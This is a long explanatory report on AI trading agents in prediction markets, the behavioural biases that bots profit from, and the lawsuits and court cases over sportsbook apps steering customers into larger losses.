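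This method works even against unbiased bettors, since someone with a perfectly accurate estimate of Bitcoin's chances would still lose. It can also work without a computer. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport temperature sensor to win weather bets.

### Language models with real money

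*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could trade profitably on their own. Six models each started with $10,000 and traded on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model could search the web, write notes and trade without a person's approval. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market. From 9 February, the models also traded real money on Polymarket.

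| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return, 57 days | Polymarket return, four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | No trades |

The models could choose from all of Polymarket's markets but only from 29 preselected series on Kalshi. Better choices may explain part of the difference in returns, but the models also traded much less on Polymarket. On both platforms they accepted existing offers, so they paid the spread instead of earning it as makers do. Their losses are therefore weak evidence about how an AI market maker would perform. None of the six reached Della Vedova's threshold of 1,000 total trades, although they were clearly AI agents.

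These results are now mainly of historical interest, because every developer in the table has since released newer models. In a later, more successful trial, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) ran an AI forecasting agent on Kalshi with real money for a month. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* reports a positive return after spreads and fees. They describe the result as preliminary, and an agent with no skill can also make a profit over one month by luck. One of them works for Kalshi.

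### How newer models compare with market prices

Most tests of newer models measure forecasting rather than profit. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results while prediction-market questions from September 2026 were still open, and later gave those results to the models, so the evidence did not contain the answers. On 144 questions, the last market prices before the cutoff scored 0.176, while four models scored between 0.217 and 0.244. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had settled, scored 0.208.

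The models were almost as accurate as the market on standard sports bets. They did much worse on questions about things like album sales and awards, often because the search results lacked the necessary information. For one album, every search service returned sales projections of 46,000 or less, but traders were already almost certain that sales would pass 50,000, and the album sold 61,000.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) found a smaller gap with other models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It compared eight models' forecasts on 54 questions with Polymarket prices from just before 1 July 2026. With access to search, six of the eight were about as accurate as the market, and the best three were slightly better. Without search, all eight were worse.

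This result may be inflated because the questions had already been settled when the models searched for evidence. When Tao and colleagues searched after the event, the results all but gave away the answer on up to 92% of questions, even with date filters. But Wang and colleagues also screened each web page for later information, and across their full set of 287 questions, pages archived before the forecast date provided about four-fifths of the improvement from search. Leaked answers therefore probably don't explain most of the improvement, but 54 questions are too few to tell whether the best models really beat the market.

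At the 2026 football World Cup, six leading models with web search predicted every match before kickoff. They usually picked the bookmaker's favourite, and on average they got 63.9% of results right, about the same as picking the favourite every time.

Forecasting as well as the market is not enough to make money, because a trader who accepts the quoted price still pays the spread and the fee. Tao and colleagues tested a simple rule that bought whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than five cents. All four models lost money, though they lost less by holding until the result than by selling at the next opportunity. Gemini 3.8 Flash also made its own trading decisions with access to the prices, but it made no significant profit.

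### Why profit is a noisy measure of skill

Profit depends on forecasting, but also on timing, bet size and willingness to take risks, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Foresight Arena*. Gu and colleagues give an example in which a bad forecaster makes money. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens is priced at 50 cents. The true chance of the event is 60%, and the forecaster believes it is 90%. The forecast is further from the truth than the price is, but the forecaster buys at 50 cents and gains ten cents on average.

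A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can also lose. In another of their examples, an event has three possible outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Market price | 80¢ | 10¢ | 10¢ |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Measured by squared error, the forecast is slightly closer to the truth than the prices are. Using the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets, the forecaster divides each dollar in proportion to the forecast, with 64 cents on outcome 1, 32 cents on outcome 2 and 4 cents on outcome 3. On average, this returns only 72 cents, because the formula assumes that the forecast is correct and so puts almost nothing on outcome 3, which is by far the most likely.

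*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) used past market data to test how trading decisions affect an agent's results. It kept the forecasts the same and changed which trades the agent made and how large they were. These changes improved the results considerably, although the sample was modest. An agent's profit can therefore rise without any improvement in the underlying model.

Luck also makes it hard to tell whether an agent has an edge. An agent that pays no fees and buys contracts for 50 cents when they are worth 52 still has about a 31% chance of being behind after 100 independent bets. A test at the usual 5% significance level would need about 4,900 bets to have an 80% chance of showing that the agent does better than break even.

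Scoring an agent's forecasts instead of its profits removes the effect of bet size but still requires a lot of data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a researcher needs about 350 settled predictions to reliably detect an agent whose Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's. That is a large advantage, since even an agent that knew the exact odds would have it only if market prices were typically wrong by about 14 cents. Detecting an advantage half that size takes about four times as many predictions.

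An agent can also make money because the market goes up. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested language models that traded shares in large American companies. Their returns came from being invested in the stock market (beta), not from choosing better shares (alpha). They earned just as much when the researchers took away their news headlines. A full year of trading was not enough to tell most of the models apart.

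### AI, speed and capital

To isolate AI's contribution, a researcher would have to give several agents the same money, speed, fees and trading rule, and change only the model. ForecastGym comes close to this with its five-cent rule, and no model made money with it. Studies of wallets can't make this comparison, because a wallet's profits don't show whether its software uses a trained model or a few fixed rules. Chepkova reported that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable wallets were bots, but they could have profited from market making, arbitrage or fast reactions, which can all work with fixed rules.

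AI may still provide an advantage that published tests don't show, because most of them use general-purpose models and public information. A trading firm can combine a model with private data, faster connections and a lot of capital, and it has little reason to publish the results if this works. The album example suggests how much the right data could help. The forecasting results suggest that the best models have become competitive with market prices, which would make them more useful to firms that already have the other advantages.

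Ordinary people are using AI agents too. The investing app Public now lets customers use them to trade Kalshi contracts (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*), and Chepkova describes a similar agent, Polystrat, that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded cryptocurrency with their users' own money for 21 days. The study found that the software and rules around the model determined how the agents behaved, so two products built on the same model could handle their users' money very differently.

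An AI agent may be on the losing side of a trade, and the retail customer who owns it then pays for its mistakes. Even an agent that forecasts as well as the market could lose its owner a lot of money if it accepts offers all day and night.

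## Which behavioural biases can an algorithm profit from, and how?

A behavioural bias is a predictable error in judgement or choice. A trader can profit from other people's biases without knowing anything special about an event. An algorithm can find a bias in old trades by grouping contracts by price and counting how often each group paid out. If contracts that pay $1 sold for 8 cents but paid out only 6% of the time, the algorithm can sell every new contract it sees at that price. This requires no forecast of the event, so a bot with a few fixed rules can do it as well as an AI agent.

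### Overrating small chances

People who overrate small chances pay too much to bet on unlikely events. Suppose a contract with a 6% chance of paying a dollar sells at 8 cents. On average, the buyer loses 2 cents, or 25% of the amount spent. The seller puts up the other 92 cents and gains 2 cents on average, or about 2%. Paying Kalshi's taker fee would raise the buyer's loss to about 30%.

The seller's gain is small, and six times in 100 the seller loses the whole 92 cents. Someone who sells one such contract on each of 100 unrelated events has about a 15% chance of losing money overall, but with 1,000 such events the chance is well under 1%. Bots have an advantage because they can trade thousands of contracts at once, even if they have no better information than a person would. But the seller's money is tied up until the result is known. If that takes a year and the exchange pays no interest,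 2% is a poor return, which may be one reason such prices persist.

Favourite-longshot bias is the pattern in which bets on unlikely outcomes return less per dollar than bets on likely ones. In Kalshi data up to April 2025, Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. The bias appeared even in the most heavily traded fifth of contracts and in the fifth with the largest average trades, though it looked weaker in 2025 than in 2024. Cheap contracts did especially badly on the last day of trading. The paper compares this with an earlier finding from the exchange InTrade, where contracts on losing teams were overpriced in the last 15 minutes of a game. A bot could profit from that error by selling those contracts.

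### Three answers from the same Polymarket trades

The largest test on Polymarket, *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (September 2026), gives a less clear result. It uses the same 588 million trades as Akey and colleagues and compares what buyers paid with what the contracts paid out, before fees and assuming everyone held until the outcome was known. Its finding on longshots depends on how it averages the returns.

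| What counts equally | Return below 10¢ | 95% interval | Return at 90¢ or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Every contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Every event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Suppose one event has a single longshot that returned 10%, and another has nine longshots that each lost 10%. The average return is −8% across contracts but zero across events. Similarly, longshots on Polymarket tended to have worse returns in events with many contracts. Their returns were even worse in the events where people spent the most on them, which is why the average dollar lost so much more than the average contract.

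The return per dollar matters most for consumer protection because it measures what buyers as a group lost. It is also the least certain of the three, and its interval includes zero. The average longshot token cost only 1.17 cents, so a single upset can pay its buyers almost a hundred times their stake and change the total. Without contracts at 2 cents or less, the loss per dollar is 23.8%, with an interval from 12.8% to 34.7%, which is fairly strong evidence that people overpay for contracts between 2 and 10 cents. The event average shows a gain, but it becomes a loss of 4.9% if longshots include everything below 20 cents.

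The bias also varies by subject. Longshot buyers lost 46 cents per dollar in politics and 13 cents in crypto, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. The study found no sign of the bias in sports. In weather markets, the average longshot contract lost 25%, but the average dollar spent on longshots gained 25%. A bot that sold the same dollar amount of every weather longshot would therefore have made money, even though sellers as a group lost money.

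Overrating small chances explains only part of these results at best. When each contract is weighted equally, the largest gaps between prices and outcomes are in the middle of the price range. Contracts at about 35 cents paid out nearly 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and contracts at about 60 cents paid out 7 points more often. Longshots were also a small part of the market. Buyers spent $274 million on them, out of $22.5 billion in settled markets. At the estimated loss rate, those buyers lost about $53 million over more than three years.

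### A taste for lottery-like payoffs

Some people know that the odds on a longshot are poor and buy it anyway because they enjoy a small chance of a large win. This preference need not involve any error, but an algorithm can profit from it the same way it would from a mistake, by selling the longshot.

Parlays suit this taste because they combine several ordinary bets, called legs, into one longshot. At standard sportsbook odds, a $1 bet on a single leg returns about 95.5 cents on average, a loss of 4.5%. A parlay of four independent legs returns 0.955⁴, or about 83 cents, a loss of 17%. If each leg is a coin flip, the parlay wins one time in 16, so a fair payout on a $1 bet would be $16, but it pays $13.28.

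A bettor would lose the same 17% by putting a dollar on the first game and then staking the entire payout on each of the next three. Either way, the sportsbook's margin applies to the same money four times, which a bettor who thinks of the cost as 4.5% may not realise. Parlays with linked legs are even harder to price. For example, a team is more likely to win if its striker scores, so multiplying the two chances doesn't give the fair price of that parlay.

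Kalshi users request a quote for the parlay they want rather than picking one from an order book. Professional traders respond with prices, which the user can accept or refuse. Sportico found that retail users lost about $117 million on these parlays between January and April 2026. According to Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data* (2026), they staked around $800 million, so they lost about 15 cents per dollar. Predicted's *Do Parlays Pay the Bills* gives Sportico's breakdown, in which about $82 million went to the professional traders and $35 million to Kalshi in fees. Sportsbooks typically keep 18% or more of the money bet on parlays.

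The losses continued to grow. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Beginning to Mirror the Retail Economics* (2026) reports a Bloomberg estimate of $294 million in losses for 2026 up to July, excluding fees.

These totals may understate what parlay buyers lose, because takers can also bet against a parlay. Sports Illustrated describes takers as a near-perfect stand-in for retail users, since only professionals can quote prices. ON360's *Kalshi Parlay Bettors Losing Far More Than Headline $294M Figure Suggests* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of an analysis by the trade publication Gambling Insider, separates people who bet on parlays to win from those who bet against them, over two weeks in July. The first group staked $226 million and lost $79 million, or 35 cents per dollar. The second staked $204 million and won $43 million. Together, the two groups lost only 8.4 cents per dollar.

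The 35-cent figure is a poor guide to a normal fortnight because it includes the World Cup final, on which parlay buyers lost 86 cents per dollar. These figures imply that about $51 million of the $79 million in losses came from that one match. On the other 13 days, parlay buyers lost 16.6 cents per dollar before fees, close to the 17% in the four-leg example.

In a sample of 135,426 open parlays from one of Kalshi's main product categories in May 2026, Predicted's *How Big Is Kalshi's Combo Parlay Market Really* found that 99.89% of the legs were sports bets. The Polymarket study, however, found no longshot bias in sports. The platforms and periods differ, but the two findings suggest that small margins on each leg could make parlay buyers lose heavily even if they don't misjudge any single game.

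### Overconfidence

Overconfident traders are too sure of their own judgement, so they accept prices that more cautious people would refuse, and they may trade more often. A maker can profit from this even if people's errors point in opposite directions. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents. One person is sure it is worth 60 and pays 53 cents for Yes, and another is sure it is worth 40 and pays 53 cents for No. A maker who sells to both collects $1.06 and pays out $1 whichever outcome occurs. Each buyer expects to gain 7 cents but loses 3 on average.

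The best evidence on Kalshi is indirect. Bürgi and colleagues found that the average contract bought by a taker lost 31.5% after fees, compared with 9.6% for makers. These averages count each contract equally, so the many very cheap contracts strongly affect them. They adapt Whelan's model, in which the more confident traders become takers. In the model, modest disagreement and a slight tendency to overrate small chances were enough to reproduce the pattern in the data.

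The paper infers takers' beliefs from prices, so a good fit doesn't prove that they are overconfident. Some may be in a hurry. On Polymarket, the average longshot contract lost 31% for buyers who accepted a seller's offer and 3.5% for those who posted their own. But when every dollar is weighted equally, the losses were 22% and 18%, so the way people bought longshots doesn't explain most of the money lost on them. A direct test would be to ask traders for their own probabilities and compare these with what happened.

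### Chasing losses

Chasing losses means betting more to win back money already lost. Whoever takes the other side can profit from this even if the contract isn't mispriced, because the usual margin applies to a larger total stake.

A bettor might stake $110 on a coin flip at standard odds, double the stake after every loss, and stop after one win or four losses. This bettor would finish ahead by between $30 and $100 in 15 cases out of 16, and lose $1,650 in the other. The average loss is $20, compared with $5 for a single bet. Because chasing losses usually works in the short run, a person's own experience can make it look like a good strategy.

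There is much less evidence on loss chasing in prediction markets than on longshots. The Roosevelt Institute mentions researchers' concern that users will bet more and more to recover losses, but gives no data on how often this happens. Measuring this requires seeing how each person's stakes change after a loss, which Kalshi's public data can't show because the trades are anonymous. Polymarket's wallet records would allow a rough test, though it would miss anyone who switched wallets after a loss.

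Data from a bet-tracking app show that people can lose their money faster on a product with a lower margin. *Prediction Market Parlays Have Lower Margins Than Sportsbooks* (O'Boyle, 2026) describes a study of users of the app, Juice Reel, by analysts at the investment bank Citizens. Parlay bettors lost 18% of their bankroll on prediction markets and 12% at sportsbooks. The analysts attributed the difference mainly to bet size, which averaged $66 on prediction markets and $34 at sportsbooks. Kalshi called the research "misleading and inaccurate", partly because it left out many successful traders. The app's users may also be unusual, and larger bets have many possible causes besides chasing losses.

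### Buying what is in the news

People tend to buy things that have caught their attention. In a prediction market, a headline about a possible event may attract buyers of Yes even if the event is no more likely than before. If they push the price of a contract with a 40% chance up to 50 cents, those who buy at that price lose an average of 10 cents per contract, or 20% of what they paid. A bot that sells to them puts up 50 cents per contract and gains an average of 10.

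The closest evidence comes from "mention markets", in which people bet on whether a public figure will say a particular word. Futurism's *Getting Hosed* reports that the *Wall Street Journal* found worse returns in these markets than on most Las Vegas slot machines. The Roosevelt Institute estimated that Kalshi takers had lost over $16 million on mention markets by May 2026.

Traders also favour Yes in markets that have little to do with celebrity or gossip. InGame reports that, in the Kalshi trades Bartlett and O'Hara studied, traders chose Yes 56.3% of the time on broad subjects such as share indices and inflation. People may therefore prefer Yes for reasons unrelated to the news, perhaps because betting that something will happen feels more natural. To separate this preference from the effect of news, a study would need to compare trades just before and just after a headline that contained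 no new information.

Selling after a headline also exposes the market maker to adverse selection, because it cannot distinguish a speechwriter who buys Yes on a word in tomorrow's speech from a fan who buys Yes after seeing a clip of the last speech.

### Is there a fixed group of victims?

The Polymarket study tested part of the idea that bots exploit the same gullible people again and again. Each month, it identified the tenth of wallets that had bought longshots most heavily over the previous six months, after adjusting for how much and in which categories they traded. It then measured how those wallets did the following month.

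These wallets tended to keep buying longshots. They made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value, and 30% of them were still in the top tenth six months later, compared with the 10% expected by chance. But they lost 22.0 cents per dollar on longshots, almost the same as the 20.3 cents that other wallets lost. They accounted for 22.6% of gross losses, slightly less than their share of the spending.

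The study also divided wallets into five groups by experience, and all five lost money on longshots. The most experienced group lost 22 cents per dollar and the least experienced lost 38. Experienced wallets still accounted for 58% of gross losses on longshots that the buyer never resold, because they bought so many. Some of these wallets may belong to professionals who buy a longshot as one part of a larger trade.

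Most of the money therefore comes from a wide and changing set of buyers, and the price of the contract predicts their losses better than their past habits do. Known longshot buyers accounted for a tenth of the wallets and 22.6% of the losses, so a rule that protected only them would miss more than three-quarters of the losses. They still lost about 2.6 times as much per wallet as everyone else. The study covered only one habit, so its results don't rule out a stable group of people with another, such as chasing losses or betting more than they can afford.

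### Trading passively, targeting and inducing

A bot can profit from other people's biases in three ways. It trades passively if it posts or accepts an offer on terms open to everyone, without choosing whom it trades with. It targets someone if it picks out a person or account based on evidence of bias. It induces an error if it causes the mistake it profits from, for example by spreading a false rumour.

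| Way of profiting | Example | Possible in an anonymous order book? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading passively | Selling a 6% chance to anyone for 8 cents | Yes |
| Targeting | Quoting a worse price to a customer who rarely refuses | No, except by choosing markets that attract biased people |
| Inducing | Starting a rumour, then selling to those who believe it | Yes |

An anonymous order book matches offers by price and hides who made them, so a bot can't offer a bad price only to a particular person. It doesn't need to, because anyone who wants the overpriced contract can buy it. But a bot's operator can choose markets based on who is likely to trade there. Michael Boss, a former professional poker player who makes 60 trades a minute on Kalshi, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the easiest money would be in sports. "Sports has the attention of all the sick young men, I guess," Futurism quotes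 him as saying.

Polymarket's order book is less private, because its ledger records which wallet made each trade. A bot could use these records to list habitual longshot buyers, much as the Polymarket study did. The list would have limited value, because the bot could not offer those wallets a special price, and other longshot buyers lose just as much per dollar.

Kalshi's parlay system gives makers more opportunity to target individual bettors. Kalshi's technical documentation for *Get RFQs* lists an identifier for the creator of each quote request, which Kalshi elsewhere calls a "public communications ID". If a user keeps the same ID, a maker could record how that user's past parlays turned out and adjust the user's next quote. The Citizens analysts said that makers can identify the people they trade with, and so seek out recreational bettors and avoid skilled ones. Kalshi's objections,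 as quoted by O'Boyle, concern the analysts' data and do not address whether makers can identify bettors.

Targeting doesn't always make the price worse for the customer. A maker that recognised a customer as uninformed would no longer need the wider spread that protects it against insiders, and competition from other makers might force it to charge less. According to ON360, Leonidas Mastrokostas, an independent maker on Kalshi's parlay markets, argued that competition will eventually reduce bettors' losses. But makers have little reason to compete on price when a customer will accept any quote, and the published loss figures do not show whether makers charge such customers more.

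Traders can induce errors even when they are anonymous. A trader can start a rumour on social media and trade anonymously through the order book while it spreads. A trader can also post large orders and cancel them before anyone accepts, so that others see demand that doesn't exist.

The party that induces an error may also differ from the one that profits most from it. Kalshi has filled pages of its app with suggested parlays, including one with 18 legs on a basketball playoff game that offered $185 for a $1 bet. Sports Illustrated reported that a few thousand people lost a total of $48,000 on it. If the suggestion led them to overrate their chances, Kalshi helped cause the error. The market makers who priced the parlay could profit from that error without persuading anyone to bet.

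## How do betting and trading apps steer people towards losing more?

A betting or trading app can treat every customer differently, unlike a trader in an anonymous order book, who can't pick out a particular person to trade with. The company behind the app knows what each customer has bet, how much they deposit after a loss and when they open the app, and it decides what they see next.

### Dark patterns, persuasion and temptation

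A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users into choices they would not make if informed and unhurried. An app might accept a deposit with one tap but require six screens to withdraw money, so that some customers give up and bet it instead. An advertisement showing friends enjoying a match is ordinary persuasion, because it hides nothing that a customer needs to know. A tempting parlay may be a bad bet, but selling it is honest if the price is clearly stated and the customer understands it and still wants the bet.

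The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator of investment firms, describes sludge and dark nudges in *OSC report sheds light on dark patterns*. Sludge is any part of an interface that stops users from making the choice they want. Dark nudges make it easier for users to choose something against their own interests. The six withdrawal screens are sludge, and the one-tap deposit may be a dark nudge.

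Whether a design is a dark pattern can depend on who sees it. Most people can ignore a $20 offer on their phone, and some are glad to have it. But it may bring back someone who has decided to stop betting and would have stuck to that decision if given time to think. A company that sends the offer to everybody reaches such people by accident, but one that targets the people most likely to respond may end up sending it mainly to them.

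### How a sportsbook values a customer

Much of the public detail about these methods comes from a lawsuit that Baltimore filed in April 2025 against DraftKings and Flutter, the owner of FanDuel. DraftKings and FanDuel have about 70% of the American online sports betting market. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2025) contains allegations, not findings, and much of it relies on press reports and on articles by companies that sell software to sportsbooks. The city makes several important claims "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but can't yet prove.

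The city's account centres on lifetime value, the total income a company expects from a customer. A sportsbook can estimate this from how often a person bets, how much they stake and how long similar customers stay. Someone who stakes $200 a week at the standard −110 odds loses about $9 a week on average, or $945 over two years. The city alleges that DraftKings and FanDuel use machine learning to forecast each customer's value, then choose offers and notifications to raise it.

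Many businesses try to earn more from each customer, but a sportsbook earns what its customers lose. Frequent bets, larger stakes, long sessions and new deposits after a loss all raise the forecast of how much a customer will be worth, and they are also warning signs of a gambling disorder.

Sky Bet, one of Flutter's British brands, reportedly recorded at least 186 attributes of each customer, including their susceptibility to marketing. The city treats this as evidence of how the American companies behave. It is weaker evidence about DraftKings than about FanDuel, which Flutter also owns.

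Companies can also use the same data to protect people. According to the complaint, some companies in Britain and elsewhere, including a FanDuel affiliate, use customer data to identify people they should cut off or to send messages encouraging restraint.

### What a bonus bet is worth

In March 2025, both companies gave $150 in bonus bets to new customers who bet $5. Customers had to use the bonus within seven days, in bets of no more than $25, so using all of it took at least six bets. Baltimore alleges that the companies chose this structure to encourage daily gambling.

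The $150 bonus is worth much less than $150. A winning bettor normally gets back the stake as well as the winnings, but a bonus bet usually pays only the winnings. A $25 bonus bet on a coin flip at standard odds pays $22.73 half the time, so it is worth $11.36, and the six bets that make up the bonus are worth about $68. The sportsbook recovers that $68, on average, once the customer has bet $1,500 of their own money at the same odds.

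A customer can get more from the bonus by betting on something unlikely. The four-leg parlay in the previous section loses an average of 17 cents per dollar of real money, but a $25 bonus bet on it is worth about $19, because not getting the stake back matters less when the prize is large. If the promotion allows parlays, customers who make the best use of the bonus are therefore practicing a type of bet that will be expensive once the bonuses run out.

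The companies used to call some introductory offers "Risk-Free" bets, and renamed them after bad publicity. In one DraftKings promotion from February 2025, the terms appeared only after the customer clicked a link. This is a fairly good candidate for a dark pattern, since some people would presumably decline the offer if the advertisement gave its value as $68.

### Why offers can end up with the wrong people

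Existing customers receive bonuses too. Suppose a sportsbook sends a $20 bonus bet to each of two people who have just lost, and both use it on a coin flip at standard odds. The offer also leads them to bet more of their own money at the same odds.

| | Casual bettor | Person chasing losses |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money staked because of the offer | $40 | $1,000 |
| Sportsbook's average gain on those bets | $1.82 | $45.45 |
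| Average cost of the bonus | $9.09 | $9.09 |
| Average profit on the offer | −$7.27 | +$36.36 |

A program that tries out offers and repeats the profitable ones will soon send them mostly to people who chase losses. This can happen even if the program has no data on who has a gambling disorder and no one at the company intends it.

Baltimore alleges, on information and belief, that both companies monitor deposits after losses to find "engaged" players. If so, they have the records that researchers would need to measure loss chasing.

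Apps have a strong incentive to find heavy losers because a small share of customers supplies much of the profit. The city cites a House of Lords report that found 5% of customers supplied 60% of the British online gambling industry's profits. This means the average customer in that group brought in more than 28 times as much profit as the average customer outside it. Some of these heavy losers are rich enough to afford their losses. The city alleges that DraftKings and FanDuel do not regularly check the incomes of their biggest customers, and without such checks the companies can't easily tell which customers can afford to lose that much.

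### Why winners face limits

Sportsbooks lose money on customers who predict games better than they do, so they often restrict how much those customers can bet. DraftKings' chief executive, Jason Robins, has said, "People who are doing this for profit are not the people we want."

A reasonable defence of limiting winners is that it could benefit ordinary customers. A maker who can't avoid informed takers has to widen the spread for everyone, as in the coin example at the start. Similarly, a sportsbook that had to accept large bets from experts might offer everyone worse odds.

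Baltimore objects to sportsbooks limiting skilled bettors while encouraging people who can't stop. Suppose ten customers each stake $1,000 a month. Nine lose 5% and the tenth wins 5%, so the sportsbook makes $400. If it cuts the winner's stakes to $100 and persuades two of the losers to double theirs, it makes $545. Of the extra $145, $45 comes from limiting the winner, which costs the other customers nothing, and $100 comes from the two people who now bet more.

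Professionals have responded by imitating people with a gambling problem. The complaint quotes Isaac Rose-Berman, who writes about the industry, on a professional whose bot logs in to his accounts between 2 and 4 a.m. every day, as if he couldn't get through the night without checking his bets. Another requests withdrawals and then cancels them. These are anecdotes, but the professionals have money at stake if they misjudge how sportsbooks behave. Their tactics suggest that signs of poor self-control help an account keep its high limits. Sportsbooks may just be using software to identify people who don't bet like professionals, however, rather than to find addicts.

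### Loyalty schemes and VIP hosts

FanDuel and DraftKings both reward customers for betting more. FanDuel members earn five points for every dollar they stake, and their status depends on each month's points, so someone who takes a month off can lose their status. DraftKings lets customers keep their status until the end of the following year, but its highest tier is invitation-only and requires at least 175,000 credits.

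The most active customers get a personal contact, whom DraftKings calls a VIP host. The city says hosts can see their customers' activity in real time and message them directly. In a 2024 job advertisement, FanDuel said it expected VIP account managers to "increase player activity and drive revenue".

The complaint quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with a psychiatrist who lost $400,000 on gambling apps. She told her DraftKings host by email that she was doing terribly at its online casino games and wanted to try a different game or quit gambling completely. She also asked for a bonus. The host added $500 to her account and wished her luck. She told the newspaper that she often put off quitting because a bonus was due in a few days, and that another offer would then draw her in.

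The host knew that the customer was thinking of quitting and gave her a reason not to, though a defender could say that he only gave her what she asked for. In another case, a FanDuel customer told The Athletic that he had tried several times to quit, and that after a few days without a bet he would get a text from his VIP representative. One text offered him a $200 bonus bet. These two accounts are examples of what hosts can do, and they are too few to establish how often it happens.

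### Micro-bets and notifications

Apps can also increase losses by letting people bet more often. A person who puts $10 on a match at standard odds loses about 45 cents on average. In-play betting lets people keep betting during the match, and micro-bets are in-play bets on small events, such as whether a batter will get a hit. Someone who makes 40 separate $10 bets loses about $18 on average, even if the margin on each bet is no higher. The results also come quickly, so a person who wants to win back a loss can try again before cooling off.

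Notifications bring people back to the app. In one message reproduced in the complaint, DraftKings told a customer, "This past week your biggest payout was $50.00", and asked who they were backing this week. Such a message can be true and still mislead, because it mentions only the payout. A customer who staked $120 that week and got back only the $50 would be $70 down.

### What Baltimore has to prove

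Baltimore's case depends on a city ordinance that prohibits "unfair, abusive, or deceptive trade practices". The city wants fines and a court order to stop the practices, but not compensation for bettors. A bonus advertisement that hides its terms could be deceptive, but a truthful $200 offer to someone who is trying to quit is not, so the city would have to persuade a court that the offer is unfair or abusive.

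The two sides have so far argued mostly about which court should decide the case. The companies moved it to federal court, and Judge Stephanie Gallagher sent it back to state court in November 2025. She thought Maryland's own courts should be the first to say what "unfair" and "deceptive" mean in online gambling (The Daily Record, *Baltimore's lawsuit against DraftKings sent back to state court*, 2025). The companies appealed, which put the main claims on hold, and they were still arguing for federal court in March 2026 (Briseño, *DraftKings, FanDuel Seek Federal Court For Baltimore Suit*, 2026).

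FanDuel says that it follows all laws, including those that Maryland's gambling regulator enforces. The city points out in its complaint that the regulator's rules forbid licensed sportsbooks from taking bets in a way that may harm the public. A court would still have to decide whether personal offers break this rule.

Two bettors have sued in Philadelphia under product liability law, which lets people seek compensation for harm from defective products. Each blames features promoting micro-bets, parlays and notification offers for losses of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *NFL, DraftKings, FanDuel Sued Over Addictive Product Designs* (2026). Their claims include defective design and failure to warn. In July 2026, DraftKings and FanDuel asked a Philadelphia court to dismiss a suit over two gamblers' addictions, according to Dawson's *FanDuel and DraftKings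 move to dismiss Philadelphia gambling addiction lawsuit* (2026). DraftKings is also in a separate dispute with the city. After an investigation into its business, the company asked a federal court to stop Philadelphia from enforcing a consumer protection ordinance, Dawson reports in *DraftKings files federal suit to block Philadelphia consumer law* (2026).

Individual bettors who sue have to show that the app's design caused losses they would otherwise have avoided. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe how much the same person would have bet on a plainer app. If the companies choose notifications by measuring how customers respond, as Baltimore alleges, their records could show how much extra betting each type of message produces. Plaintiffs could ask a court to make the companies hand over these records, but usually only after the early disputes in the case are resolved.

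### Consent and the problem gambler

An English case was instead based on data protection law. The claimant, known in court as RTM, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company put cookies on his devices or browser, processed his personal data and sent him targeted marketing. He argued that this was unlawful and had led him to gamble more and lose more.

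The main question was whether RTM had consented to the marketing. He had taken deliberate actions that indicated consent, but the High Court ruled in January 2025 that his consent was not valid. The judge's reasoning was unusual. In a passage quoted in Information Rights and Wrongs' *"Consent" must be assessed objectively, says Court of Appeal* (2026), she accepted that RTM wanted the marketing, and "even perhaps craved it", but placed him in a small group of people whose gambling decisions were already out of control. She thought consent forms and information meant very little for them.

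The Court of Appeal overturned this ruling on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, explaining that the test of consent is objective. The company has to show that the customer did or said something that signified agreement, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what the customer was thinking. Whether the particular customer was vulnerable and less able to make independent decisions is also irrelevant to this test.

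Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, had both suggested that consent could depend on whether the company knew, or should have known, that a customer was a problem gambler. The court rejected that too. A company whose model correctly identifies someone as a problem gambler could therefore still rely on that person's consent to marketing.

The objective test has a practical advantage, because a company can't know what every customer is thinking when they tick a box. Under the High Court's approach, two people could read the same words and tick the same box but have a different legal status. A clearer form can help someone who has misunderstood the offer. But an objective test does little for someone whose main problem is self-control, because they crave the offer and will agree to it however clear the form is.

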